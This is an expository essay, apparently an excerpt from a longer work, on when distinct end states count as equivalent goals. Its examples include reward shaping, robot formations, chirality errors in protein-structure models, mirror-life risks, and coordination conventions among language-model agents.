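Whether a 7 is a good answer depends on what the person asking wants, so any rule for grouping end states has to take account of how good they are. Let u(x) be a number that says how good the state x is. A transformation g is a symmetry of the evaluation if

u(gx) = u(x)

for every state x. Two end states that g turns into one another form a single goal only if g meets this condition. A symmetry of the dynamics is not enough, because it guarantees only that the system reaches both end states in the same way and holds them equally firmly.

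For example, the spring in a rocker light switch pushes the rocker to one side or the other. The mechanism is symmetric between the two positions, but someone who wants to read needs the one that turns the light on. The opposite case is a roof with a steep side and a shallow side, and an identical water butt under each gutter. Rain runs off the two sides differently, so swapping them is not a symmetry of the dynamics. But a gardener who needs a bucketful of water doesn't care which butt it comes from.

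The condition covers every state because few systems finish exactly where they should. Suppose someone using the square-root program minds errors ten times as much when the answer is negative. The two exact roots are equally good to this person, but the program stops slightly short of them, so the positive answer is better in practice.

The transformations that meet the condition form a group, since combining two of them or undoing one also leaves u unchanged. This makes it possible to state a goal up to symmetry, by giving one acceptable end state and a group. The target set is then the orbit of that state. The host of the round-table dinner, for example, could write down one seating and add "or any rotation of this". (If two end states are really one state with two labels, they pass automatically, provided that u rates the state and not the label.)

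### When two goals are the same

The numbers that u assigns are partly arbitrary. Suppose someone rates tea 0, coffee 6 and hot chocolate 10. They would choose coffee over a coin toss between tea and chocolate, because the toss is worth 5 on average. Doubling every rating and adding 3 gives 3, 15 and 23, and coffee still wins, by 15 to 13. Squaring the ratings keeps the drinks in the same order but reverses this choice, because the toss is then worth 50 and coffee 36. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant are the only changes that preserve every preference between gambles, a result cited in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

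Whether u(gx) = u(x) holds does not depend on which of these scales is used. But a transformation can preserve every preference without making the states it relates equally good. If someone values each pound equally, giving them £100 more in every outcome adds 100 to every rating and changes none of their choices between gambles, though they would still rather have the extra £100. A reflection cannot do this, because reflecting a state twice restores it. If each reflection added 100 to the rating, two would add 200.

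A version of this question arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards that arrive step by step, and later rewards usually count for less. Suppose a robot is three steps from a door and gets 5 points for going through it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so walking straight to the door is worth 5 × 0.9² = 4.05. To speed up learning, a designer adds 2 points for every step towards the door. Walking straight there is now worth 9.47, but stepping forwards and backwards forever is worth 10.53, so the best policy (rule for choosing actions) never reaches the door.

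Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified the bonuses that avoid this problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero wherever a run ends. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, here 0.9. Let the potential be −6 at three steps from the door, −4 at two, −2 at one and 0 at the door. The first step forwards earns 0.9 × (−4) + 6 = 2.4, and stepping back again costs 1.4. The bonuses for walking straight to the door are worth 6 in total, and so are the bonuses for pacing to and fro forever. Every route from the same starting point gets the same total, because each step's bonus subtracts the potential that the previous one added. The bonuses therefore cannot change which route is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from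 multiplying them all by a positive number, may change the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

If we know the environment, many more reward functions count as the same. Skalse and colleagues classify these functions by what someone wants to work out from them.

| What someone needs from the reward | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Every preference between gambles on whole runs | Multiplying by a positive number; potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; changing rewards for steps that never occur |
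| The expected value of each action | Moving reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average |
| The best actions in one environment | Anything that leaves the same actions best |

The last two rows hold only for a fixed environment. Suppose a lever releases a red or a blue ball with equal chance. One goal awards 4 points for red and none for blue, and another does the reverse. Pulling the lever is worth 2 points on average under both, so it is worth pulling in the same situations. If a technician then fills the machine with only blue balls, pulling the lever is worth nothing under the first goal and 4 points under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose outcome probabilities change, two reward functions that gave it the same value before the change can give it values that differ by any amount afterward.

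The lever example also shows the difference between equivalent goals and equivalent end states. Two goals are equivalent if they lead to the same choices, and two end states are equivalent under a goal if they satisfy it equally well. When the machine holds both colours, wanting red and wanting blue are equivalent goals, but a red ball and a blue ball are not equivalent end states under either goal.

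### Merging states and actions

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and the rewards. An MDP homomorphism maps an MDP onto a smaller one that works in the same way. It merges actions as well as states, because equivalent states often call for different actions. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses homomorphisms that come from a symmetry group, so each orbit becomes one element of the smaller MDP, which is a quotient of the original.

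A robot might move along a corridor of five squares, numbered −2 to 2, with an identical charging point at each end. Moving left from square −1 is equivalent to moving right from square 1, so we can fold the corridor in half by recording only the robot's distance from the middle and renaming the actions "outwards" and "inwards". On the three squares without chargers, the full corridor has six combinations of square and action, and the folded corridor has three. The best policy in the folded corridor is to always move outwards. This also works in the full corridor if the robot picks a side when it starts in the middle.

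Now suppose the left charger is twice as fast. The robot moves as before, so the folded version still predicts its distance from the middle correctly. But it cannot represent the fact that a robot in the middle should go left. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) avoids this mistake by requiring a symmetry to preserve both the transitions and the rewards. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) considers symmetries of the dynamics alone. Those can help predict what an action will do, but they do not justify merging the end states.

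### Four robots on a floor

In formation control, engineers program a group of robots to move into a given shape and hold it. The robots often measure only their distances and directions from one another, so the engineers have to describe the shape without saying where it is or which way it faces.

Four robots on a flat floor have eight coordinates in total. Two describe the position of the whole group and one describes its heading, which leaves five for the shape. Suppose the shape is a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles that share a side, with robots 1 and 2 at the ends of the shared side. The triangles have five distinct sides, so requiring those five distances to be one metre seems enough to specify the shape.

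This is the right number of distances, but they allow two shapes. Robots 3 and 4 can be on opposite sides of the line between robots 1 and 2, as intended, or on the same side, which would put them in the same spot. A sixth distance, of √3 (about 1.73) metres between robots 3 and 4, rules out the second shape.

Specifying all six distances still allows a mirror image, because reflection preserves every distance. For the rhombus, this matters only if the robots have different jobs, because reflecting it in the line through robots 1 and 2 swaps robots 3 and 4 but leaves the outline unchanged.

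Other shapes really do change. Put the robots at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0), so that they form a letter L. The mirror image has its foot at (−1, 0) and looks like a J. No amount of turning makes it an L again, even if the robots are identical. To exclude it, engineers can specify a signed area. For a triangle with corners (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃), this is

S = ½[(x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₁) − (x₃ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)].

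As *Directed Formation Control of n Planar Agents with Distance and Area Constraints* (2019) explains, S is positive if the corners are listed anticlockwise, negative if they are listed clockwise, and zero if they lie on a line. Going from the corner of the L to its foot and then to its top gives S = 1. The same route round the J gives S = −1.

Adding the signed area to the goal does not guarantee that the robots will reach it. *On a hierarchical control strategy for multi-agent formation without reflection* (Sugie, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) analyses three robots, two of which stay fixed at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) while the third should complete an equilateral triangle at (0, 1.73). The third robot moves downhill on an error that combines the distances with K/2 times the squared error in signed area, where the engineer chooses K. When K is zero, the error along the vertical line midway between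 the fixed robots is a double well, with equally low points at 1.73 and −1.73.

Any positive K makes the mirror-image position worse than the correct one. However, at K = 0.6 the point (0, −1.54) is still a stable resting place, and the robot ends up there if it starts close enough. This wrong resting place becomes unstable when K passes 1.46 and disappears above 1.5. So when K is small, the robot can still settle near the mirror image even though the evaluation excludes it.

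Which symmetries the goal should allow depends on what the formation is for. Sugie and colleagues accept any shift or turn of the whole formation, but they don't let robots change places. *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026) describes a system that lets a user draw a shape for the robots to form, such as the letter "a". The system uses signed angles to exclude the mirror image while still allowing shifts and turns. If someone has to read the result, the goal may also need to exclude some turns, since a "b" turned upside down is a "q".

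For four identical robots in an L, the acceptable changes might be as follows.

| Purpose of the formation | Shift | Turn | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding identical microphones at set distances | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying an L-shaped worktop with its polished side up | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spelling an L for a camera overhead | Yes | No | No |
| Blocking four particular doorways | No | No | No |

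### Mirror-image molecules

Molecules can pose the same difficulty as the L and the J. A carbon atom attached to four different groups can hold them in either of two mirror-image arrangements. Chemists call such an atom a chiral centre and a molecule's handedness its chirality. Most amino acids, the units of proteins, have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things build their proteins almost entirely from the left-handed ones.

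For practical purposes, chemistry is symmetric under reflection. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Chirality Generalization by Axial Vectors for Hetero-Chiral Protein-Peptide Interaction Design*, describe a way of finding drugs that relies on this symmetry. Right-handed peptides (short chains of amino acids) last longer in the body because the enzymes that break down proteins do not recognize them. To find one that binds to a natural protein, chemists make the protein's mirror image and search for an ordinary left-handed peptide that binds to it. They then make the mirror image of that peptide, which binds to the natural protein.

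This works because the final pair is a reflection of the whole pair in the experiment. Reflecting only the peptide would usually spoil the fit. The proteins in a patient's body have a fixed handedness, so a drug and its mirror image are generally not equally good.

Programs that predict the shapes of proteins therefore need a measure of error that treats mirror images as different. A measure that compares only the distances between atoms cannot do this. According to *Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (2025), the protein model ESM3 used such a measure and added a second one, apparently to exclude mirror images. Similarly, *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) argues that programs that generate new molecules produce the two mirror-image forms at random if they use only distances and angles.

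DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which made protein structure prediction accurate enough for wide use, compares positions as well as distances. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, call its measure the frame-aligned point error. Three backbone atoms in each amino acid fix a set of axes, with the third axis always following the right-hand rule. The measure compares where every atom lies along each amino acid's axes in the prediction and in the real structure, and penalizes the differences.

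Turning or shifting the whole protein moves the axes with it, so the recorded positions stay the same, but reflecting the protein changes them. Suppose an atom lies at (2, 1, 1) on one amino acid's axes. If we reflect the protein in the plane of that amino acid's three backbone atoms, those atoms and their axes stay where they are, but the other atom moves to (2, 1, −1), so the prediction is wrong by 2 units for that atom. Jumper and colleagues describe this measure as the program's main source of chirality. *Hierarchical Hybrid-Coordinate Flow Matching for Accurate and Physically Plausible Apo-to-Holo Protein Generation* (2026) states that its intended symmetries are turns and shifts, and it leaves out reflections because left- and right-handed proteins are biologically different.

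The network itself can also fail to distinguish mirror images. Yang and colleagues prove that the usual kind of network that respects both rotations and reflections gives an amino acid and its mirror image the same internal code. They add cross products to remove the reflection symmetry while keeping the rotation symmetry. The cross product u × v of two vectors is a third vector at right angles to both.

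For example, take three vectors u, v and w of length 1, at right angles to one another, with u × v = w. Reversing all three is equivalent to a reflection followed by a rotation, but it leaves u × v unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. The sum w + (u × v) therefore has length 2 before the reversal and 0 after it. A network that uses such lengths can distinguish the two forms, and its output still does not depend on the molecule's orientation, because rotating a vector does not change its length.

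### Handedness in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, including drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model drops AlphaFold 2's axes and predicts atom coordinates directly. The evaluation rightly treats some end states as equivalent. For example, if a structure contains several copies of the same protein, it matches predicted copies to real ones in whatever order fits best.

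AlphaFold 3 also makes mistakes about handedness. Abramson and colleagues report a chirality error rate of 4.4 per cent on PoseBusters, a test with 428 structures of small molecules bound to proteins. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* also gives this as a rate for small molecules, so it does not mean that 4.4 per cent of predicted proteins are mirror images. The program made 25 predictions for each structure and ranked them by score, dividing the score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped the protein. A wrong-handed prediction was therefore very unlikely to rank first unless nearly all 25 had a serious fault.

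Later tests on other molecules found much higher error rates. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* (Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found chirality errors in 30 to 40 per cent of small molecules from two larger collections. In the paper's own tests, 85.8 per cent of 900 AlphaFold 3 models of 15 sugar chains had at least one error in their three-dimensional chemistry, most often a chiral centre with the wrong handedness. Sugars are hard to model correctly because they have many chiral centres, and a single wrong one makes the model wrong.

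*Has AlphaFold 3 Solved the Protein Folding Problem for D-Peptides?* ran 3,255 experiments, specifying the correct handedness in every input, and found that AlphaFold 3 had a 51 per cent handedness error rate for right-handed peptides. *Mirror-Peptidizer* calls this rate indistinguishable from guessing. *HighRes_Builder* instead reports that AlphaFold 3 consistently turns right-handed amino acids into left-handed ones. The two findings do not quite agree, because a program that always chose the left-handed form would be wrong about right-handed peptides nearly every time. On either account, the handedness in the input has little influence on the result.

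Goddard and Croll (2026) compared several programs on antiviral drugs bound to a protein from HIV.

| Program | Drugs with at least one wrong chiral centre |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 27 of 52 |
| OpenFold 3, second preview | 16 of 51 |
| Boltz 2 | 27 of 52 |
| Boltz 2 with steering | 3 of 50 |

Nine of the 52 drugs have no chiral centre, so AlphaFold 3 could have made a chirality mistake in only 43, and it made one in 27 of those.

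These errors have a different cause from those of a program that compares only distances. AlphaFold 3 is trained to recover the true coordinates of atoms from scrambled ones, so its training counts a mirror-image molecule as wrong. It is more like the third robot at K = 0.6, which can come to rest close to the mirror image even though its measure of error is lower at the correct position.

Steering is a direct remedy that pushes the atoms towards the correct chemistry while Boltz generates their positions. Goddard and Croll suspect that it acts too late to improve predictions of how a drug binds, because by then the program has worked out how the atoms interact without accounting for their handedness. Steering can also cause new faults. In the tests on sugars, an earlier version, Boltz-1x, made chirality errors in only 1 per cent of its models, but 22.1 per cent had malformed sugar units,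 compared with 0.9 per cent for AlphaFold 3.

A newer program, IsoDDE from Isomorphic Labs, seems to avoid the problem. Goddard and Croll cite a chart from the company's February 2026 white paper that shows how often each program places a small molecule correctly. When predictions with wrong handedness, impossible bonds or overlapping atoms are removed, AlphaFold 3's success rate falls from 42 to 13 per cent, while IsoDDE's hardly changes. The white paper does not explain how the company achieved this.

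## When does it matter which equivalent end state is reached?

A drug molecule and its mirror image are equally stable and dissolve equally well in water. They behave differently only when they meet something with a handedness of its own, such as a protein. Other equivalences can fail in the same way. Let u(s, e) say how good it is for a system to be in state s when its surroundings are in state e. Transforming the system and its surroundings together may make no difference:

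u(gs, ge) = u(s, e).

Applying a symmetry g to both a system's end state s and its surroundings e makes no difference to how good the end state is. If the surroundings are themselves symmetric, as water is, then ge is the same as e, so transforming the system alone makes no difference either. But if the surroundings lack this symmetry, ge differs from e, and gs may not be as good as s.

### Memory cells

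A common type of memory cell contains two inverters, circuits that turn a high voltage into a low one and a low voltage into a high one. Each inverter's output is the other's input. If the left output is high, the right one is low, which keeps the left one high. The reverse arrangement is just as stable, so the cell has two end states, and swapping left and right turns each into the other.

Engineers want a memory cell's two states to be symmetric, because electrical noise would corrupt a less stable state more often. But the rest of the chip is not symmetric, because its wires connect to particular sides of the cell, so a high left output counts as 1 and a high right output as 0. Eight cells that read 01000001 store the number 65, and reversing the first cell changes the number to 193. Reversing every cell and exchanging its wires would leave all the stored numbers unchanged.

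Before data is stored in a cell, it doesn't matter which state the cell is in. When the chip is switched on, tiny manufacturing differences between each cell's two inverters make many cells return to the same state they took the last time. The resulting pattern can matter, though, because engineers can use it like a fingerprint to identify a particular chip.

### Left or right on the road

Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. Suppose a share p of drivers keep right. Someone who keeps right is in the path of the 1 − p of oncoming drivers who keep left, and someone who keeps left is in the path of the p who keep right. When p is above one half, keeping right is safer, so more people have a reason to do it and p moves towards 1. When p is below one half, keeping left is safer and p moves towards 0. The two conventions are like the two low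 points of a double well, with the hump at one half.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of such cases in his 1969 book *Convention*. He argued that people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, and that they would have followed a different one if they had expected others to do so.

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours Norway and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Both conditions favoured driving on the right, but no driver could bring about the change by switching sides alone, so the government moved everyone at once. At 4.50 in the morning on 3 September, the few vehicles on the roads stopped, crossed to the other side, and waited until 5.00 before driving on.

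Even this reflection was incomplete. The doors on Swedish buses would now have opened onto the road instead of the pavement, so bus companies had to rebuild or replace the buses.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Life's amino acids are nearly all left-handed, while the sugars in its DNA are right-handed. It remains unclear why life has this handedness rather than the opposite, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. A bacterium with every molecule reversed should work just as well by itself. According to *Microbial Primer*, a mirror-image version of the gut bacterium *E. coli* would probably look unremarkable in a laboratory culture, although it would need mirror-image sugars and amino acids.

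Nobody has made a mirror organism. Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned in *Science* in December 2024 that doing so could be catastrophic (*Confronting risks of mirror life*). Kate Adamala had previously worked towards making mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

Two of the 38 scientists behind the warning described the danger of mirror bacteria outside the laboratory in an article for Think Global Health. Experiments suggest that immune systems do not easily recognize or clear mirror-image molecules, so mirror bacteria might cause fatal infections in an unusually wide range of species. The viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria would probably have trouble attacking them too. A population in the environment could then spread like an invasive species and become a continuous source of infection.

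The two scientists think research on individual mirror-image molecules, such as right-handed peptide drugs, should continue, because these molecules cannot multiply or evolve.

The mismatch could also limit the bacteria, since most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. *Microbial Primer* says the first mirror microbes would probably be fragile and survive only in strictly controlled conditions. But some nutrients, such as ammonium, have no handedness. Ordinary *E. coli* can also use a surprising number of right-handed amino acids, so its mirror image might be able to use left-handed ones. Adding the ability to use other nutrients would be much easier than building a self-replicating cell.

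A second reply concerns the immune system. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some ordinary bacteria have right-handed amino acids in their outer capsules. A vaccine made from the right-handed amino acid chains in the anthrax bacterium's capsule produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. Mammals would therefore have some defence against mirror life, but they probably could not produce the stronger response that involves T cells, because they cannot cut mirror-image proteins into the fragments that T cells recognize. The paper concludes that relying on the weaker response is "likely not ideal". This qualifies the original warning, but most of it still holds.

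The 2024 warning estimated that somebody could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying. But in March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to build them was growing, since laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the United States start work on laws and treaties now, because they take a long time.

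If every other organism on Earth were reversed too, the bacteria would be no more dangerous than ordinary ones, so the added risk comes from reversing only the bacteria.

### Bodies with mirrored organs

About one person in 10,000 has situs inversus, in which the organs of the chest and abdomen are mirrored. The heart points to the right and the liver is on the left. Most of these people are healthy, because every organ still fits the ones next to it. Their molecules have the usual handedness, so they can eat ordinary food. The reversal occasionally causes problems with things from outside the body. For example, a donor heart nearly always comes from someone with the usual arrangement, so a surgeon has to reroute blood vessels to connect it.

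People with heterotaxy have some organs in the usual arrangement and others reversed or misplaced. Many have severe heart defects because the heart and the large blood vessels do not match. The usual arrangement and its complete mirror image both work, but a body cannot safely combine parts of the two.

Experiments on mice show how a body's organs normally end up on matching sides. In mice with two copies of a mutation called *iv*, about half have mirrored organs. William Layton proposed in 1976 that the normal gene directs organs to the usual side, and that without it the side is random. If five organs were each placed on a random side independently, all five would match only one time in 16. Full reversal is much more common than that in these mice, so a single early event seems to influence the whole body. That event does not always align every organ, and some of the mice have mixed arrangements.

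Later experiments identified the event as a flow of fluid across the embryo. Early mouse embryos have a small pit lined with cilia, tiny hairs that spin and drive fluid to the left. In *iv* mice, the cilia do not move. In 1998, Shigenori Nonaka and colleagues found that mice without these cilia also developed with random handedness. In 2002, they pumped fluid across embryos. A strong enough flow to the right reversed the organs of normal embryos, and in *iv* embryos the direction of the flow determined the handedness.

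The cilia spin in one direction because their proteins have a particular handedness, so a mouse made of mirror-image molecules would presumably have its heart on the right.

### Averaging equivalent solutions

An average also combines parts of different solutions. The average of √2 and −√2 is 0, which is farther from a solution than any other number between them. On the Mexican hat, the average of two opposite points in the trough is the top of the bump. Averaging the conventions of driving on the left and driving on the right would put cars in the middle of the road.

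Training can lead a program to average equivalent answers even if no one intended it. Suppose we train a program to give a number whose square is 2, and half of the example answers are 1.414 and half are −1.414. If the penalty is the squared difference from the example, the average penalty for answering m is m² + 2. The program will learn to answer 0, which has an average penalty of 2. Answering 1.414 would have an average penalty of 4, even though it is correct.

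The problem goes away if we first move all the solutions to the same side. If we change −1.414 to 1.414 before averaging, the average is 1.414. Aligning the units of two neural networks before mixing their weights serves the same purpose.

### Two taxis

When several agents act together, each controls only part of the end state, so they can end up combining parts of different end states in a way that doesn't work. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. Two identical self-driving taxis earn 2 points if they go to different groups and 1 point if they go to the same one. The two perfect solutions differ only in which taxi goes to which group.

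If both taxis must run the same program and nothing distinguishes their situations, the program cannot guarantee either solution. Its best option is to toss a coin in each taxi, which earns 1.5 points on average. One taxi cannot improve on this alone, because if the other tosses a coin, they go to different groups half the time whatever the first one does.

Emmons and colleagues also describe ten robots that earn 1 point if they all take action a, and slightly more if exactly one takes action b and the other nine take action c. If the robots can't agree on who takes action b, each could take it with a probability of one tenth and otherwise take action c. Exactly one robot would then take action b only 39 per cent of the time, so they should all take action a instead.

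Identical language models also struggle with this kind of task. *Theory of Scene* (2026) finds that copies of a model that cannot communicate fail both to divide up targets when they should separate and to converge on one when they should meet. Giving the copies a public role or adding randomness still leaves them together when they should separate, while having them predict one another separates them when they should meet.

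### Ten levers

An agent can pick any of several equally good options unless its choice has to match another agent's. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game for two strangers who cannot communicate. Each chooses one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever, getting 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

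The nine best outcomes are equivalent, and the rules don't single one out. If both players choose randomly among those nine levers, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both choose the tenth lever, they always earn 0.9. If they hedge by each choosing the tenth lever half the time and one of the other nine at random otherwise, they earn only 0.25 on average.

The tenth lever gives the lowest reward for matching, but it is the only lever in an orbit by itself. Reordering the nine equal levers leaves it in place, so both players can identify it from the rules alone.

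Programs often learn such games by self-play, in which a program practises with a copy of itself. In the lever game, self-play settles on one of the nine levers and earns 1 point in training. But separate runs settle on different levers, so programs from different runs fail when they play together. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, makes a program practise with a copy whose labels have been shuffled by a random symmetry of the game. A program that always chooses lever 3 then matches its partner only one time in nine, while a program that chooses the tenth lever always matches. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) restricts players to strategies that treat the nine levers alike, which also leads them to the tenth lever.

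Hu and colleagues then tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about which to play. The five colours are interchangeable, so programs can develop private codes. In one pair, the first program hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner interpreted it as "play your second card".

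| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.1 | 22.1 |

Card prediction is an extra exercise in which the program learns to tell whether a card is safe to play or discard. By itself it helped slightly more than other-play did, so arbitrary use of the colours was not the only cause of failure. In a small test with 20 people, the best other-play program averaged 15.75 with a human partner, and the best existing self-play program averaged 9.15.

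Removing symmetries does not always leave a single answer. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers, see each other's choices, and then play again. If they matched the first time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. No relabelling of the levers turns repeating into switching, so the symmetry between the levers gives no reason to prefer either. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a two-stage lever game to show that other-play needs an additional rule for breaking such ties.

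### Conventions that seem natural

People often coordinate better than the rules of a game would suggest, because some options stand out. Game theorists call these options focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two people who must choose the same number from 1 to 100 without communicating. The numbers are formally equivalent, but some are more likely to occur to both people.

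A focal point works only if it is the same for everyone. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which the first player sees a cat or a dog and the second has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points for both, and a wrong one costs 10. The first player can signal for free by turning a light on or off, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player can see the animal. (Each player can also end the game for a small reward.)

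The signalling codes "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good, but the players need to use the same one. If they choose independently at random, their codes match only half the time and they average 0 points. Removing the wall instead guarantees 5 points.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro identified the choice of code as arbitrary but still used "on means cat". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 called "on means dog" the natural convention, so the two lost points when they played together. Programs that models wrote for the same game often relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

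When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it did not send a usable signal, even though two copies might be expected to favour the same code. It removed the wall in about 5 per cent of games, down from 75 per cent, but it always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw.

Telling the models to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace solved the problem in this game, and they consistently removed the wall. The same instruction made the models too cautious in games where players had time to establish a convention during play. Most of these models date from 2025, but newer ones were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, removed the wall much less often than GPT-5.2.

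### How groups of language models agree on a name

Agents that meet repeatedly can develop a convention. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in groups of 24 copies of a language model (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each encounter, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters as a name. They gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 otherwise. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters, but the instructions never mentioned a group.

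At first the agents rarely matched. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, then one spread until all the agents used it. With three of the four models tested, the agents agreed within about 15 rounds. With the oldest, Llama 2, they took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

The letters are equivalent under the rules, so each should win equally often, but some won much more often than others. This is easy to explain when the agents can choose from the whole alphabet, because individual agents strongly prefer A from the start. It is harder to explain when the only options are Q and M, because agents with no memory show no clear preference between them.

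| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. The evidence for it is strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude. A fair coin tossed 40 times would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

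Llama 3.1's bias towards M appeared after two encounters. After one encounter, an agent nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched from one that had not, so Q and M were still about equally common. But an agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. Without a bias, an agent with the opposite history would choose Q equally often, but it did so only 45 per cent of the time. Over the most common histories, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time in their third encounter. M then matched more often, which led more agents to choose it.

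The payoffs are therefore symmetric under swapping the letters, but the dynamics are not equivariant. This also qualifies the claim that the bias belongs only to the group. A single agent has no clear preference before its first encounter but develops one once its record contains two failures. Interactions within the group then amplify this small preference until the outcome is nearly certain.

The last two columns of the table come from a test of how firmly each convention holds. The researchers started with a group that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. With Llama 3 agents, a minority of 2 per cent was enough to overturn agreement on Q, but overturning agreement on M took 13 per cent. The two end states are equally good for the agents, but M has a larger basin of attraction.

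*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports similar symmetry breaking among 24 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and examines whether agreement in such groups comes from reasoning, bias or chance. With Q and M, agreement seems to come mostly from bias for Llama 3.1, whereas chance plays a larger part for Claude.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may just be reproducing text about coordination games from their training data. They gave the instructions to 14 models, and most correctly identified the type of game and the best strategy after a match, which is to repeat the same move.

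In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that this knowledge would not be enough for a whole group to agree. Different pairs match on different letters at first, so if every agent kept repeating its first success, the group would stay divided. When asked, the models also assumed they were playing against a single partner.

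The bias is even harder to explain by leakage, because knowing the rules of a coordination game gives no reason to prefer M to Q. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that all started with Q switched to M without any committed agents pushing them, although a player who only wanted to match the others would have stayed with Q.

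## How much optimization does reaching one of several equivalent end states show?

When 24 agents can each choose any of ten letters and all end up using M, their agreement is an achievement. If the letters are equally good, settling on M rather than Q adds nothing to that achievement. One way to separate the agreement from the choice of letter is to ask how unlikely each was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of this kind. Take all the possible states and work out what share of them are at least as good as the one the system reached. The amount of optimization is

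bits = −log₂(share).

A result in the best half of the possible states counts as one bit of optimization, a result in the best quarter counts as two, and each further halving adds one more.

Suppose a robot has to lay a square rug in the right place on a floor. There are 256 possible places and four orientations in each, which makes 1,024 equally likely arrangements. If the rug has a stain that must go under the sofa, only one arrangement is acceptable, and reaching it shows 10 bits of optimization. If the rug has no stain and looks the same in all four orientations, four arrangements are equally good. These make up 4/1,024, or 1/256, of the total, so reaching any one of them shows 8 bits.

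Pooling N equally likely end states into one target lowers the measured optimization by log₂ N bits. For the 24 agents, agreement on M counts as 79.7 bits, and agreement on any letter counts as 76.4. Yudkowsky's rule automatically pools equivalent states because it counts every state at least as good as the one reached, so the result depends on which states the evaluation ranks as equal.

The number of bits also depends on very slight preferences. If the owner likes one way round slightly more than the other three, the favourite is worth 10 bits and the others 8, just as if the preference were strong. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another by comparing each with the worst possible outcome. But adding a terrible outcome that never happens can then make the result as low as one likes, and the post ends without a satisfactory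 measure.

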